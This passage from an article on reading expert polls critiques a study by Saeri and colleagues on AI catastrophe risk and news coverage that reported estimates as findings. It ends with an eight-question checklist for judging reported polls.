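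The experts didn't have to say whether the catastrophe they had in mind was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some AI risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The "pragmatic mitigations" were also vague, since the instructions mentioned only "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The researchers kept the description short to avoid steering people, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

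The study is more informative about where experts agree. Saeri and colleagues counted ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible as consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. By this strict rule, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases they rated "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those they rated "moderately vulnerable". The researchers think that better data could settle many of the disagreements about vulnerability, while those about responsibility are mostly about values. The magazine's panel has never separated these two kinds of disagreement.

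The news coverage lost some of this care. The title of MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), is fair because a warning is an opinion. But IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) opens by reporting that the panel "has found" a very real risk of an international catastrophe, when the experts had estimated that risk, not observed it.

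### A checklist for reading a reported poll

1. What exactly did the statement say, and did it name the organizations and the standard?
2. How many people answered, and how many chose the midpoint?
3. Who picked the panelists, and how many organizations have they seen from the inside?
4. How often has this panel given the same kind of verdict before?
5. How likely would this result have been if the claim were false?
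6. Had the panelists already read the other evidence you are relying on?
7. Does the article report an opinion as a finding?
8. Could anyone check the answer later, and has anyone done so?
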